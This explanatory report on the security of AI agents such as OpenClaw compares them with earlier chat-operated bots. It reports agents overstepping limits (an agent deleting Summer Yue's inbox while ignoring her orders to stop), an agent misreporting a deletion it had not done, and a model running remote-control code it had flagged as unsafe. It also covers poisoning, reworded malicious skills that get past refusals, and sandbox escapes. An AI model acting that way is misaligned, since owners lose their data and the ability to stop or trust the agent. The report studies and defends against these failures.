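Wang and colleagues tried three defenses on Sonnet 4.5, the model most vulnerable to poisoning. One added facts about risk to the memory file, such as a note that refunds can't be reversed. Another added general safety rules to the instructions. The third added a security skill with a checklist for the agent to use before acting, including the action's intent and whether the agent could undo it.

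| Defense on Sonnet 4.5 | No poisoning | Poisoned knowledge | Poisoned identity | Poisoned skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts about risk | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety rules | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist worked best, probably because it made the agent examine each action just before taking it. It had to be loaded at the start of every session because the agent didn't use it otherwise. It helped much less against poisoned skills. A skill can contain a program that runs directly on the computer, so the model may never see the harmful step it is supposed to check.

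The fourth defense was an instruction to all four models to be careful about changing their knowledge and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. On average, this cut the share of malicious changes they accepted from 87% to 5%. But the share of harmless changes they accepted also fell, from 100% to about 6%, so the models were refusing nearly all changes, whether or not they were malicious.

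That may be less of a failure than it seems, because the instruction told the agent to wait for approval, and an owner who wanted a harmless change could still have approved it. But owners would get more approval requests and may soon start to approve them without reading. The rule was also only an instruction to the model, and Sonnet 4.5 still accepted 16.8% of the malicious changes.

### What a resistance rate means

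The models in these tests date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may resist better. For example, in Kodathala's tests of attacks based on *Agents of Chaos*, Claude Fable 5 resisted every attack, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Those attacks mostly involved people posing as someone with authority, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models would resist poisoned memory or hidden text in a contact's name.

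A model can also get a perfect score on a small test and still pose a real risk. Claude Fable 5 passed all 40 runs, but if the runs were independent, a model that failed 7% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same. Each scenario appeared five times, so the runs weren't fully independent and the uncertainty is larger than that.

Low failure rates matter less if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

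`1 − (1 − p)^n`

With a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts give the attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who posts instructions on a popular web page may get that many attempts from different people's agents without extra work. Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual chance may be lower, because a model may resist the same wording every time, or higher, because an attacker can learn from each failure. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, because they may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack.

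After the fix to the Hubot email script, by contrast, *p* was zero for any attack that depended on the shell interpreting the sender's text, so repeated attempts would not help. An owner who chooses a model by its resistance rate gets a lower *p*, which is worth having, but still has to consider how much damage one successful attack could do.

### Misunderstood orders

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. The owner asking about the iPad might get the wrong answer because the agent found the receipt for a different iPad. The agent might also send the brother the entire receipt, including the owner's address, because it interpreted "send him the answer" too broadly.

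Operations bots could carry out a mistaken order too, such as when an engineer typed the wrong server's name. But the mistake was visible in the command, and the bot added no interpretation of its own. The one misunderstanding these bots were prone to was treating a remark about a command as the command itself, and a bot avoided this if it acted only when the whole message matched a command.

The tests without poisoning in *Your Agent, Their Asset* are closer to this kind of failure, since nobody had tampered with the agent's files. Sonnet 4.5 still took the harmful action 26.7% of the time, though the rate for everyday orders should be much lower because the researchers chose requests that could cause harm. Reminding the model of the risks cut the 26.7% rate to 8.3%, and the checklist almost eliminated the harmful actions. These measures can therefore help a lot if an owner worries mainly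 about misunderstandings, even though they would only partly protect against an attacker.

Defenses against injection don't help in the same way when the agent misreads its owner's instructions. Marking an email as untrusted, for example, won't prevent that mistake. A clearer instruction might, and so might having the agent ask the owner before it does anything irreversible.

After something goes wrong, the owner needs to know whether the agent was attacked or misunderstood a command. David C recommends recording what the model read and wrote, along with its tool calls. If the record includes an emailed request for the action the agent took, the owner has probably found an attack. If only the owner's words suggest that action, a misunderstanding is more likely. Poisoned memory makes this harder to judge, because an attacker's sentence from weeks earlier can look like one of the agent's own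 notes. An owner who finds an unexplained refund should therefore read the agent's memory and instruction files before blaming the wording of the command.

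## How much can one accepted message do?

A message to an operations bot can trigger only commands that someone has already written. OpenClaw's model writes its own shell commands, so one accepted message can lead to almost anything the owner could do at the keyboard. OpenClaw has a filter that checks the text of each command, but researchers have reported dozens of flaws in it. Other defenses work better because they reduce what the agent can reach or prevent outside text from determining its actions. The strictest also keep the agent from completing many ordinary tasks.

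### The command list as a limit

An intruder who had taken over a GitHub engineer's chat account in 2013 could have deployed code, changed a server's settings and posted graphs, because Hubot had scripts for all of these. No request, however worded, would have made Hubot copy a customer database unless somebody had written a script for that.

Some commands were still dangerous. Deployment puts new code on production servers, so an intruder who could also change the code could have run whatever they liked there. But the team could work out in advance the worst that each command on the list could do, and require a second factor or a colleague's approval for the dangerous ones.

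A command list works only if its commands are narrow. If a bot uses StackStorm's example pattern for running any shell command, its list restricts nothing in practice. The flaw in Hubot's email script had the same effect. Broad credentials are a less visible weakness. If a bot that only restarts servers holds an administrator's token, its command list limits the people who give it orders, but not someone who steals the token.

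### Amazon's chat tool

AWS Chatbot, now called Amazon Q Developer in chat applications, lets people control Amazon's cloud from a chat channel. At first they could do little more than monitor their systems. In November 2021, AWS (2021) announced that Slack users could also run commands that change things, such as the number of servers in use. According to AWS, the tool now accepts commands for most of the cloud's services, so what a message can do is limited by permissions rather than by a short list of scripts.

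AWS's *Understanding Amazon Q Developer in chat applications permissions* describes several layers, which combine roughly like this:

`allowed = what the role permits AND what the channel's guardrails permit, minus operations refused to everyone`

A role can belong to one person or to the whole channel. A channel role gives every member the same permissions. AWS suggests personal roles for channels where new members shouldn't be able to act as soon as they join. Guardrails are limits that an administrator sets on the channel, and they override both kinds of role. If the guardrails allow only reading, even a member with an administrator's role can only read.

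The tool refuses some operations whatever the role, including managing user permissions or encryption keys and reading files from Amazon's main storage service. AWS also rules out displaying secret keys. An intruder in an administrator's Slack account therefore couldn't use the tool to grant themselves more access or read those files, but could still delete servers if the role and guardrails allowed it.

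When AWS widened the set of commands in 2021, it gave existing customers a "protection policy" that kept roughly the old limits. An administrator has to remove this policy before anyone can use the new commands. The tool can also answer questions in ordinary language, but only if an administrator adds the necessary permission to both the role and the guardrails, according to AWS's *Chatting with Amazon Q Developer in chat channels*.

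These rules apply to named operations, such as reading a stored file, not to the words someone typed. Two commands that request the same operation therefore get the same answer, even if they look different.

### When the agent writes the command

OpenClaw also has a list of tools, but the list limits the agent very little if one of the tools is a shell. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, point out that an attack can consist entirely of ordinary steps. An owner might want an agent to read a file, compress it or upload it, but an attacker can combine these steps to steal a private key. A check that looks at one step at a time may allow all three.

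The owner's main session ran outside the sandbox by default, so the agent could also reach its own program and settings. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, which examined the February 2026 code, warns that an attacker could in theory get the agent to turn off its security features.

Without firm limits, what an accepted message can do depends largely on whether the model refuses it. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 attack requests (55%) succeeded against a variant called QClaw. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) tested OpenClaw on 47 attack scenarios and found that it resisted between 17% and 83% of them, depending on the model.

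#### Judging a command by its text

OpenClaw's command filter is supposed to set a limit that doesn't depend on the model. It checks each command against the programs and options the owner allows. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 77 of the 470 advisories to this filter.

They examined three of these flaws closely. The developers had fixed them as separate bugs over three days in February, but all three came from the mistaken assumption that a command's text shows what the command will do. The shell and the programs it starts each have their own rules for interpreting text, so a command could do something other than what the filter had approved.

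Blocking more words doesn't solve this, because the filter can still interpret the next unusual command differently from the shell. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a filter that interprets commands as the shell would and rejects any it can't interpret. Such a filter is hard to build because a shell can combine programs in endless ways.

#### The same weakness in commercial products

Companies with formal security reviews made similar mistakes. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* describes tests that an IBM Research team ran on two proprietary agent systems in 2025.

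One assistant diagnosed and fixed bugs reported on GitHub. Its developers allowed only commands that agents had often used in benchmark tests, left out those they considered dangerous, and banned some risky options. But a few of the permitted commands could start other programs. As a result, someone who could only file a bug report could run code on the company's servers once the repository's owner asked the assistant to look at the report.

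The assistant ran in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files, but it could still access internal storage with copies of other repositories. The developers had treated the owner's request as consent to everything the assistant did. The testers showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a report that the model would read but the owner wouldn't see.

The other product let customers build their own agents and run Python code. When the testers asked for a program that would give them remote control of the server, the model noted that the code might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The container didn't restrict outgoing connections. It also kept files between sessions, so one customer might have been able to read another's data.

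Two products are too few to establish how common these problems are, but they show that the problems aren't limited to open-source projects that grew too quickly.

#### Containers that trusted their settings

OpenClaw's sandbox also uses containers, which it creates with a program called Docker. Suwansathit and colleagues count 39 advisories for this part of OpenClaw, 2 of them critical and 14 of high severity.

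In the case analyzed, OpenClaw passed the sandbox's settings to Docker without checking them. These settings determine which of the machine's folders the container can open and how it connects to the network. The developers assumed that only the owner would write them, but a malicious plugin or an agent with access to the settings could change them too. A bad setting could give the container access to Docker's controls, and through them to the whole machine.

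The fix added 691 lines of code and removed 6. Unlike most of the fixes to OpenClaw's sender checks, it had to add a check, because the sandbox had none of its own and relied on Docker's defaults. The new code refuses to share certain system folders or any folder that contains one. The published list of blocked folders doesn't cover an owner's ordinary documents, so an owner can still expose these by sharing the wrong folder.

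#### The finance skill

A skill can cause harm without running any command through OpenClaw. The study counts 28 advisories about plugins and skills, and its main example is a skill in the public registry that supposedly fetched data from Yahoo Finance.

The skill's instructions said that the skill needed an extra program and told the user where to get it. The agent passed this on, and an owner who trusted the agent would then download and run the program, which was malware. The skill had no financial functions.

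Neither OpenClaw's command filter nor a sandbox around the agent could have prevented this, because the owner ran the malware. The skill's files contained only directions to the malware, so scanning them for malicious programs would have found nothing.

The underlying problem was that OpenClaw treated a stranger's instructions the same as the owner's. It loaded a skill's text directly into the model's input, with no signature or other check to confirm who had written the skill or whether anyone had altered it.

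#### Rewording a malicious skill

Models reject many malicious skills, but this protection is fragile. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on ten malicious skills from OpenClaw's registry, and each model followed only one of the ten. The researchers' program then reworded the skills so that the harmful step seemed a natural part of each skill's purpose, using up to 20 runs of OpenClaw per skill.

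| Model | Original skills obeyed | Reworded skills obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

In one test, OpenClaw recognized that a skill's description was probably an attack but went on to run the attacker's command. The researchers tested only ten skills and chose ones whose harmful behavior they could observe. Even so, a model's success against the skills already in the registry is weak evidence of how it would do against someone who keeps revising them.

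### Limiting what the agent can reach

#### A separate machine and accounts

The simplest defense is to give the agent its own computer or virtual machine. A harmful command can then damage that machine, but it can't open the files on the owner's laptop unless the owner has connected the two.

A separate machine doesn't protect the accounts the agent can use. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* each had their own virtual machine, and they still gave away email from their owners' mailboxes. So the agent also needs the separate accounts that OpenClaw recommends. On the machine itself, the IBM team recommends running the agent under a user account with few permissions, so it can't change system settings or its own protections.

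#### A sandbox

A sandbox restricts the commands further. The owner chooses which folders it contains, and a command can't reach any others unless it escapes the sandbox. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) advises owners to keep passwords and private files out of the sandbox, because an attacker can still trick the agent into misusing whatever is inside.

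According to the same guide, OpenClaw versions from the spring of 2026 run commands in the sandbox by default if the required software is present. OpenClaw's August documentation still describes tools as running on the host unless the owner configures a sandbox. Owners should therefore check which default applies to their installation.

The IBM team also recommends limiting the sandbox to approved internet addresses. An agent that can read a private file but can't connect to an attacker's server has fewer ways to leak it. It can still leak information through any service it is allowed to contact, including the owner's chat app.

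Commands sometimes escape from sandboxes. Every configuration tested in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* stopped fewer than a third of escape attempts, even though adding human approval raised the best overall result to 91.5%. The paper concludes that recognizing suspicious patterns isn't enough and suggests operating-system isolation.

### Fewer and narrower tools

A tool that can only restart one of three named servers can do much less harm than a shell. The model can still choose the wrong server, but it can't delete a folder or send a file. Such a tool works much like a Hubot command, except that the owner can ask for it in any words.

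An agent with many tools can also be limited to a few for each task. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach, called a tool filter, on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. Before the agent reads any outside text, a model lists the tools the owner's request requires, and the program blocks the others. The researchers compared the filter with three defenses that leave all the tools available.

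| Defense | Attacker's goals achieved | Ordinary tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 85.0% |
| Repeating the owner's request after each tool call | 65.2% | 86.5% |
| Marking outside text and telling the model to ignore instructions in it | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| Stopping when a detector finds an injection | 21.6% | 50.4% |
| Tool filter | 17.4% | 81.7% |

The tool filter gave the most protection and lowered the task completion rate by only 3.3 percentage points. The detector protected nearly as well, but it stopped so many harmless tasks that few owners would keep it on. These figures come from 31 tasks with GPT-4.1, an older model, but the attacks were persistent. The attacking program had up to 100 runs for each task, and a goal counted if it succeeded once.

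A tool filter helps less when the task itself needs a powerful tool. On Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, a filter cut successful attacks from nine out of ten to five out of ten. A filter also can't stop an attacker from misusing a tool that the task requires, for example by making an agent that has to send an email send it to the wrong person.

### Keeping outside text from choosing actions

CaMeL, a design published in 2025, also protects the choice of actions within a task. It builds on Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans and acts and another that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the parts work together. The request about the father's iPad would go roughly like this:

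1. A planning model receives the owner's request and a description of the tools, but none of the owner's email. It writes a short program that searches the mailbox for the receipt, extracts the name of the iPad and sends it to the brother.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program. It searches the mailbox and stores the emails without showing them to the planning model.
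3. A second model reads the emails and returns the name of the iPad. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks this record against the security policy.
5. If the policy allows it, the interpreter sends the message.

If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger, the second model may return nonsense instead of the iPad's name, and the brother may receive a strange message. But the program has no step for forwarding the mailbox, and nothing in the email can add one. In effect, CaMeL has a model write a new Hubot script for each request before anyone else's text can influence it.

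The policy check in step 4 matters because a correct plan can still use the wrong data. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account number. An agent that follows its plan to pay the invoice will send the money to the attacker. A policy could prevent this by requiring the account number to come from a source the owner trusts.

#### How well it works

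In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent gives work to several others. They ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models.

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
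| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL could not improve its score. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the model may not resist attackers who adapt. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognizing an attack.

All the attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants, and the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent correctly treated the database text as data, but it put its summary into the order it gave to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model trusted the whole order, so the agent added the email to its plan.

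The researchers' fix sends orders and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any order that contains text from a tool. The fix reduced successful attacks to zero. As in GitHub's Chatops RPC, the receiver can then distinguish which parts of a request to trust.

#### What it costs

On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Sending orders and data separately lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

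Most of the failures happened because the agent had to plan before it had seen any data. The agent couldn't add a step if a search result showed that one was needed. In other cases, an agent asked for data from one period and received data from another, and the plan continued unchanged.

These tests used CaMeL without its security policies, so they measured protection against added steps but not against a false bank account number. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning the policies on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed.

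Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. If a program skips a step because of a secret, the skip reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL labeled only the results of steps that ran. They designed a programming language for agents that closes this gap, and proved in the proof checker Lean that its tracking works. An agent written in it resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks, and it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies. The large drop in completed tasks when CaMeL uses its policies may therefore come partly from how those policies are designed.

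SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, extends the approach to agents that remember things between requests. It stores earlier results with their security labels and shows the planning model only a description of each, so a poisoned note can't change a later plan. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded when SPA's data checks were on. But the checks reduced task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because they rejected plans in which outside data influenced an important action.

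### Does a limited agent lose its purpose?

People use OpenClaw for its flexibility, so an owner could reasonably object that an agent with a fixed list of commands is just Hubot with better language processing. SPA's results support this objection, since many of the tasks it refused were legitimate and depended on outside information. For example, an owner who asks an agent to pay an emailed invoice wants it to use the account number in the email.

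But an agent can be limited without a permanent list. A tool filter chooses the tools for each request, and CaMeL writes a new plan each time, so the owner can still ask for things that nobody anticipated. The iPad request suits this approach because the agent can plan every step before it opens the mailbox. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the agent failed only about one more task in 30 with the tool filter than without it.

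The performance loss may also shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found smaller losses with the strongest models. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applied the design to agents that operate a computer screen, found that success depended mainly on the quality of the planning model. Three models for operating the screen gave similar results, completing 65% to 68% of tasks within five attempts.

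The objection is strongest for work where each step depends on the last. An agent repairing a web server has to read the log before choosing what to change, so a plan written beforehand would need to cover every possible fault. A sandbox or a separate machine suits this work better, because the agent can run any command where there is little to damage. The agent may still need access to the real server at the end to make the repair, and a person could approve that change.

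Amazon's tool allows most operations but blocks a few for everyone, such as changing permissions or reading secret keys. A similar compromise could work for the owner's accounts. An owner could let an agent read and draft email freely, while the mail service, or a program in front of it, blocked the agent from forwarding the whole mailbox or changing the account's password. The block would have to apply to the operation itself, because OpenClaw's filter showed that judging a command by its text is unreliable.

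An owner could also divide the work between two agents. One could browse the web and run commands in a sandbox without access to private accounts, while the other had the mailbox and only a few narrow tools. Tasks that needed both would be somewhat less convenient. The browsing agent would also have to pass everything on as data, because the agent with the mailbox might otherwise treat a sentence from a web page as an order.

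## Can people see what the bot does and stop it?

Colleagues could follow an operations bot's work because each command and its result appeared in the chat room, and the bot did nothing more until someone typed another command. The owner of a personal agent is often the only person in the chat, and much of the agent's work never appears there. The agent can also be hard to stop. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent kept deleting a researcher's email while she sent messages telling it to stop, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

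### The shared room as a record

The record at GitHub covered more than deployments. Newland lists other questions that people no longer needed to ask, such as how the servers' load looked or whether anyone had updated the status page. Engineers also handled alarms in the chat room. When a server check failed, Hubot opened a numbered issue, and an engineer could type a command to acknowledge the alarm or silence it for a while. Silencing an alarm is sometimes reasonable but can be a bad mistake, so it helped that colleagues could see who had done it.

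Rapid7's *ChatOps for Security Operations* treats this visibility as a security measure, arguing that anyone in the room can see a malicious command and challenge it. In its example, an administrator notices logins from a foreign country and posts the logs in the chat, where a colleague explains that they are traveling. The administrator had already noticed the problem, though, and Rapid7 doesn't report a case in which onlookers caught an intruder. Rapid7 also recommends starting with bots that only post notices or answer questions, and adding identity checks and a second factor before a bot runs commands, so it evidently didn't expect visibility to be enough.

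People watching the chat also can't reliably prevent a mistake, as Hand told Vijayan when he objected to relying on the chat log. A short command may finish before anyone reads it. People who read a warning may misunderstand it, as Uber's employees did when they took the intruder's announcement for a joke. The log was probably more useful after a mistake, when a team needed the exact command to undo it.

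### What an agent's owner sees

If an owner gives OpenClaw orders in a private Telegram chat, no colleague is there to question an odd command the agent runs, and the owner may not see it either. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, most messages about tool use appear only if the owner has turned on a more detailed display. Otherwise the chat shows only the order and the reply, however many commands the agent ran in between. By default, an agent that takes orders on Telegram can also send messages on Discord if the owner has connected both.

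An AI agent's chat reply is its own description of its work, and that description can be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Ash reported deleting an email that was still in the mailbox. Hubot's deployment log could be hard to read, but it came from the programs that did the deploying and didn't depend on a model's summary.

The background runs in which OpenClaw checks its file of recurring tasks are even harder to follow. They happen every half hour, or every hour with some Anthropic logins. In each run, the model decides whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, it replies with the marker `HEARTBEAT_OK`, and OpenClaw discards the reply, including up to 300 characters of other text. If the model wrote the marker and added that it had archived two invoices, the owner wouldn't receive the note.

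Alerts reach a messaging app only if the owner has chosen where to send them. They used to go to the last app the owner had used, but OpenClaw (2026) changed this in late February because the messages were cluttering people's direct chats. The browser's chat history also hides the routine exchanges, though the full session transcript may keep them.

These defaults are understandable, because an owner who received 48 messages a day saying that nothing had happened would soon stop reading them. But they also leave the model to decide whether anything needs reporting. Owners who want to check its decisions can choose a destination for the messages and turn on the routine replies, at least for the first few weeks.

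### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts about the incident and describes her screenshot of the chat. She had asked her agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox.

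Her real inbox was much bigger, and reading it triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the program replaces the older part with a summary. Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction during this step. It still had the task of clearing out the inbox but no longer had the condition that it wait for her.

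Ying and colleagues also attribute the deletion to compaction, but they give the lost instruction as "Do not delete any emails." Yue's own wording allowed email to be deleted once she had approved the choices, so the lost instruction was an approval step. It could be lost because it was only a sentence in the conversation, not a rule that OpenClaw enforced.

The screenshot shows the agent posting its commands as it ran them. One command, labelled "Nuclear option" in a comment, was to trash everything in the inbox from before February 15 that wasn't on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent carried on. She then ran to her Mac mini and ended the processes by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment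 director*.

Yue could at least see the commands. If tool messages had been hidden, she might not have found out until the agent reported that it had finished.

Afterwards the agent told Yue that she had a "right to be upset" and said it would make her request a permanent rule. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote the rule in its memory file, which survives compaction. That makes the rule harder to lose, but it still works only if the model reads and follows it. Yue called the incident a rookie mistake.

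#### Why the messages didn't stop the agent

Yue's posts don't explain why her messages failed, but OpenClaw's code suggests a reason. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows the program before and after a change to its stop commands. Before the change, OpenClaw ended a run only if the whole message was `/stop` or one of six words:

`stop, esc, abort, wait, exit, interrupt`

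None of Yue's messages matched a stop command. Two began with "stop", but the bot treated them as ordinary messages because they contained other words. Even "stop!" may have failed, because the fix included accepting punctuation at the end.

The change added about a dozen stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", the words of two of Yue's messages. A test in the same change confirmed that her other order, "do not do that", would not stop a run. The developers reversed this before the February 24 release, and the OpenClaw release notes list "do not do that" as a stop phrase. The notes don't mention Yue, but all three of her orders to stop had become valid commands, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

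Several people told Yue that a plain "stop" would have worked, and the code supports this. But people use an agent like OpenClaw so that they don't have to learn exact commands. An owner who has given every other order in ordinary sentences has little reason to expect the emergency stop to require a message that matches a set pattern, as Hubot commands do.

If OpenClaw didn't recognize a message as a stop command, it passed the message to the model, perhaps after a delay. *Streaming and queue mode*, an unofficial guide from about March, describes a default setting that held new messages until the agent finished its current run. If Yue's agent used that setting, the model may not have read any of her messages while it was deleting her email.

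By default, OpenClaw now passes the owner's new messages to the model during a run. According to OpenClaw, the program first runs all the tool calls the model has requested, then adds the new message to the text for the model's next turn. This would help if the agent deleted 20 emails at a time and waited for the model between batches, but much less if it put the whole deletion into one command, because a new message doesn't interrupt a running tool call. One of the commands Yue saw included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

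### Logs that the agent can't edit

Yue had a screenshot, but an owner who wasn't watching would have to rely on the program's records. To be dependable, those records must come from the software that runs the tools rather than from the model's own reports. They must also be stored where the agent can't change them and be detailed enough to show what happened.

OpenClaw meets the first of these requirements. Its gateway records when each run and tool action started and finished, and how it ended, according to *Audit history*. To protect privacy, the log leaves out command details, results and message text. After a case like Yue's, it would show that the agent had used the shell many times, but not that the commands had deleted email. The owner would have to find the commands in the session transcript.

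The log also has gaps. It keeps at most 100,000 entries for up to 30 days, and a crash or a full queue can lose some. Records of messages and a more detailed record of who started each run are both off by default. OpenClaw warns that "Absence of a row proves nothing", so an owner can't use the log to rule out an action.

The gateway stores this log in a database on its own machine. An agent with unrestricted shell access to that machine can probably alter both the database and the transcripts, and an attacker who controlled the agent would have a reason to do so. Copying each entry to another computer as soon as it is written would protect the entries already copied. For a complete archive, OpenClaw recommends an outside system that receives records through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for this purpose. Few people will set that up at home, but home users can compare the agent's report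 with the records of the services it used, such as the mailbox itself.

Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent for Slack in public beta, restores some of the visibility of a shared chat room. According to Anthropic, it works in threads that everyone in the channel can read, and its code changes link back to the thread where someone requested them. In most other connected services, its actions appear under an account that the customer created for it, so the service's own log provides a second record. Claude can't change that log unless the customer has given the account permission to do so.

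Claude Tag has no single log of every task and who requested it. Administrators can export its network activity, but the export may miss some requests. Full transcripts, with tool calls and their results, are available only to companies on the Enterprise plan that have turned on a particular interface. A smaller company may therefore have to piece together an incident from Slack threads and several services' logs.

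### A stop that doesn't depend on the model

An owner can try to stop OpenClaw in several ways, and the model has to cooperate in only one of them.

| What the owner does | What responds | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Sends `/stop` or a listed phrase | The gateway | The message must contain nothing else |
| Sends any other message | The model | The model may read it late or not follow it |
| Clicks Stop in the browser | The gateway | The owner must be able to open the gateway's page |
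| Ends the program on its machine | The operating system | The owner needs access to that machine |
| Cancels the agent's access to a mailbox | The mail service | The agent's other tools still work |

The `/stop` command ends the current run, clears any waiting messages and stops the helper agents that the run started. The reply includes the number of helpers stopped. OpenClaw now also accepts stop phrases in several languages, but the list can't cover everything a frightened owner might type. "Stop deleting my email" isn't on it, so the model would have to interpret that message. The list can also change. "Wait" was a stop word in February but isn't listed in the current instructions. Owners would do better to remember `/stop` and try it on a harmless task before they connect a real inbox.

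If the agent has started a program that runs in the background, OpenClaw tells the owner to ask the agent to end it. Stopping the program then depends on the model obeying, even though the owner may be stopping the agent because it ignored instructions. Claude Tag has a similar weakness with scheduled jobs. Anthropic says anyone in the channel can list the jobs and disable one by asking Claude to do it.

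In the browser, OpenClaw lets owners read the helper agents' transcripts and stop any runs that can be canceled. Hermes Agent has fixed commands to pause or stop a repeating task, and an owner can limit the number of repeats when starting it, according to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*. That limit works even if the owner is asleep. OpenClaw's background runs also have a time limit, normally ten minutes or less, but an agent can delete a lot of email in that time.

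A stop handled by the gateway is only as secure as the gateway. OpenClaw argues that in most agent systems, one process handles the chat connections, credentials and shell under a single user account. An agent in such a system might be able to shut down or change the program that is supposed to stop it. OpenClaw describes its own gateway as separate from where commands run, but an owner loses much of that protection by letting the agent run commands on the gateway's machine.

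Yue could end the processes because she was near her Mac mini. An owner who is at work or on a plane needs another way to reach the machine, such as a remote login that doesn't go through the agent. If that isn't possible, the owner can use a phone to cancel the agent's access to the mail account. This should stop further deletions even if the agent keeps running, as long as it has no other way into the mailbox.

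Ying and colleagues propose an automatic stop for times when nobody is watching. Software in the operating system would monitor the agent's files, programs and network connections, and end the process if its behavior departed too far from normal. They present this as a design and don't report how well it works. Yue's case would be hard for this monitor to catch, because deleting old email is normal for an inbox assistant. The monitor would need to check whether she had agreed to the deletions, or at least limit how many emails the agent could delete at once.
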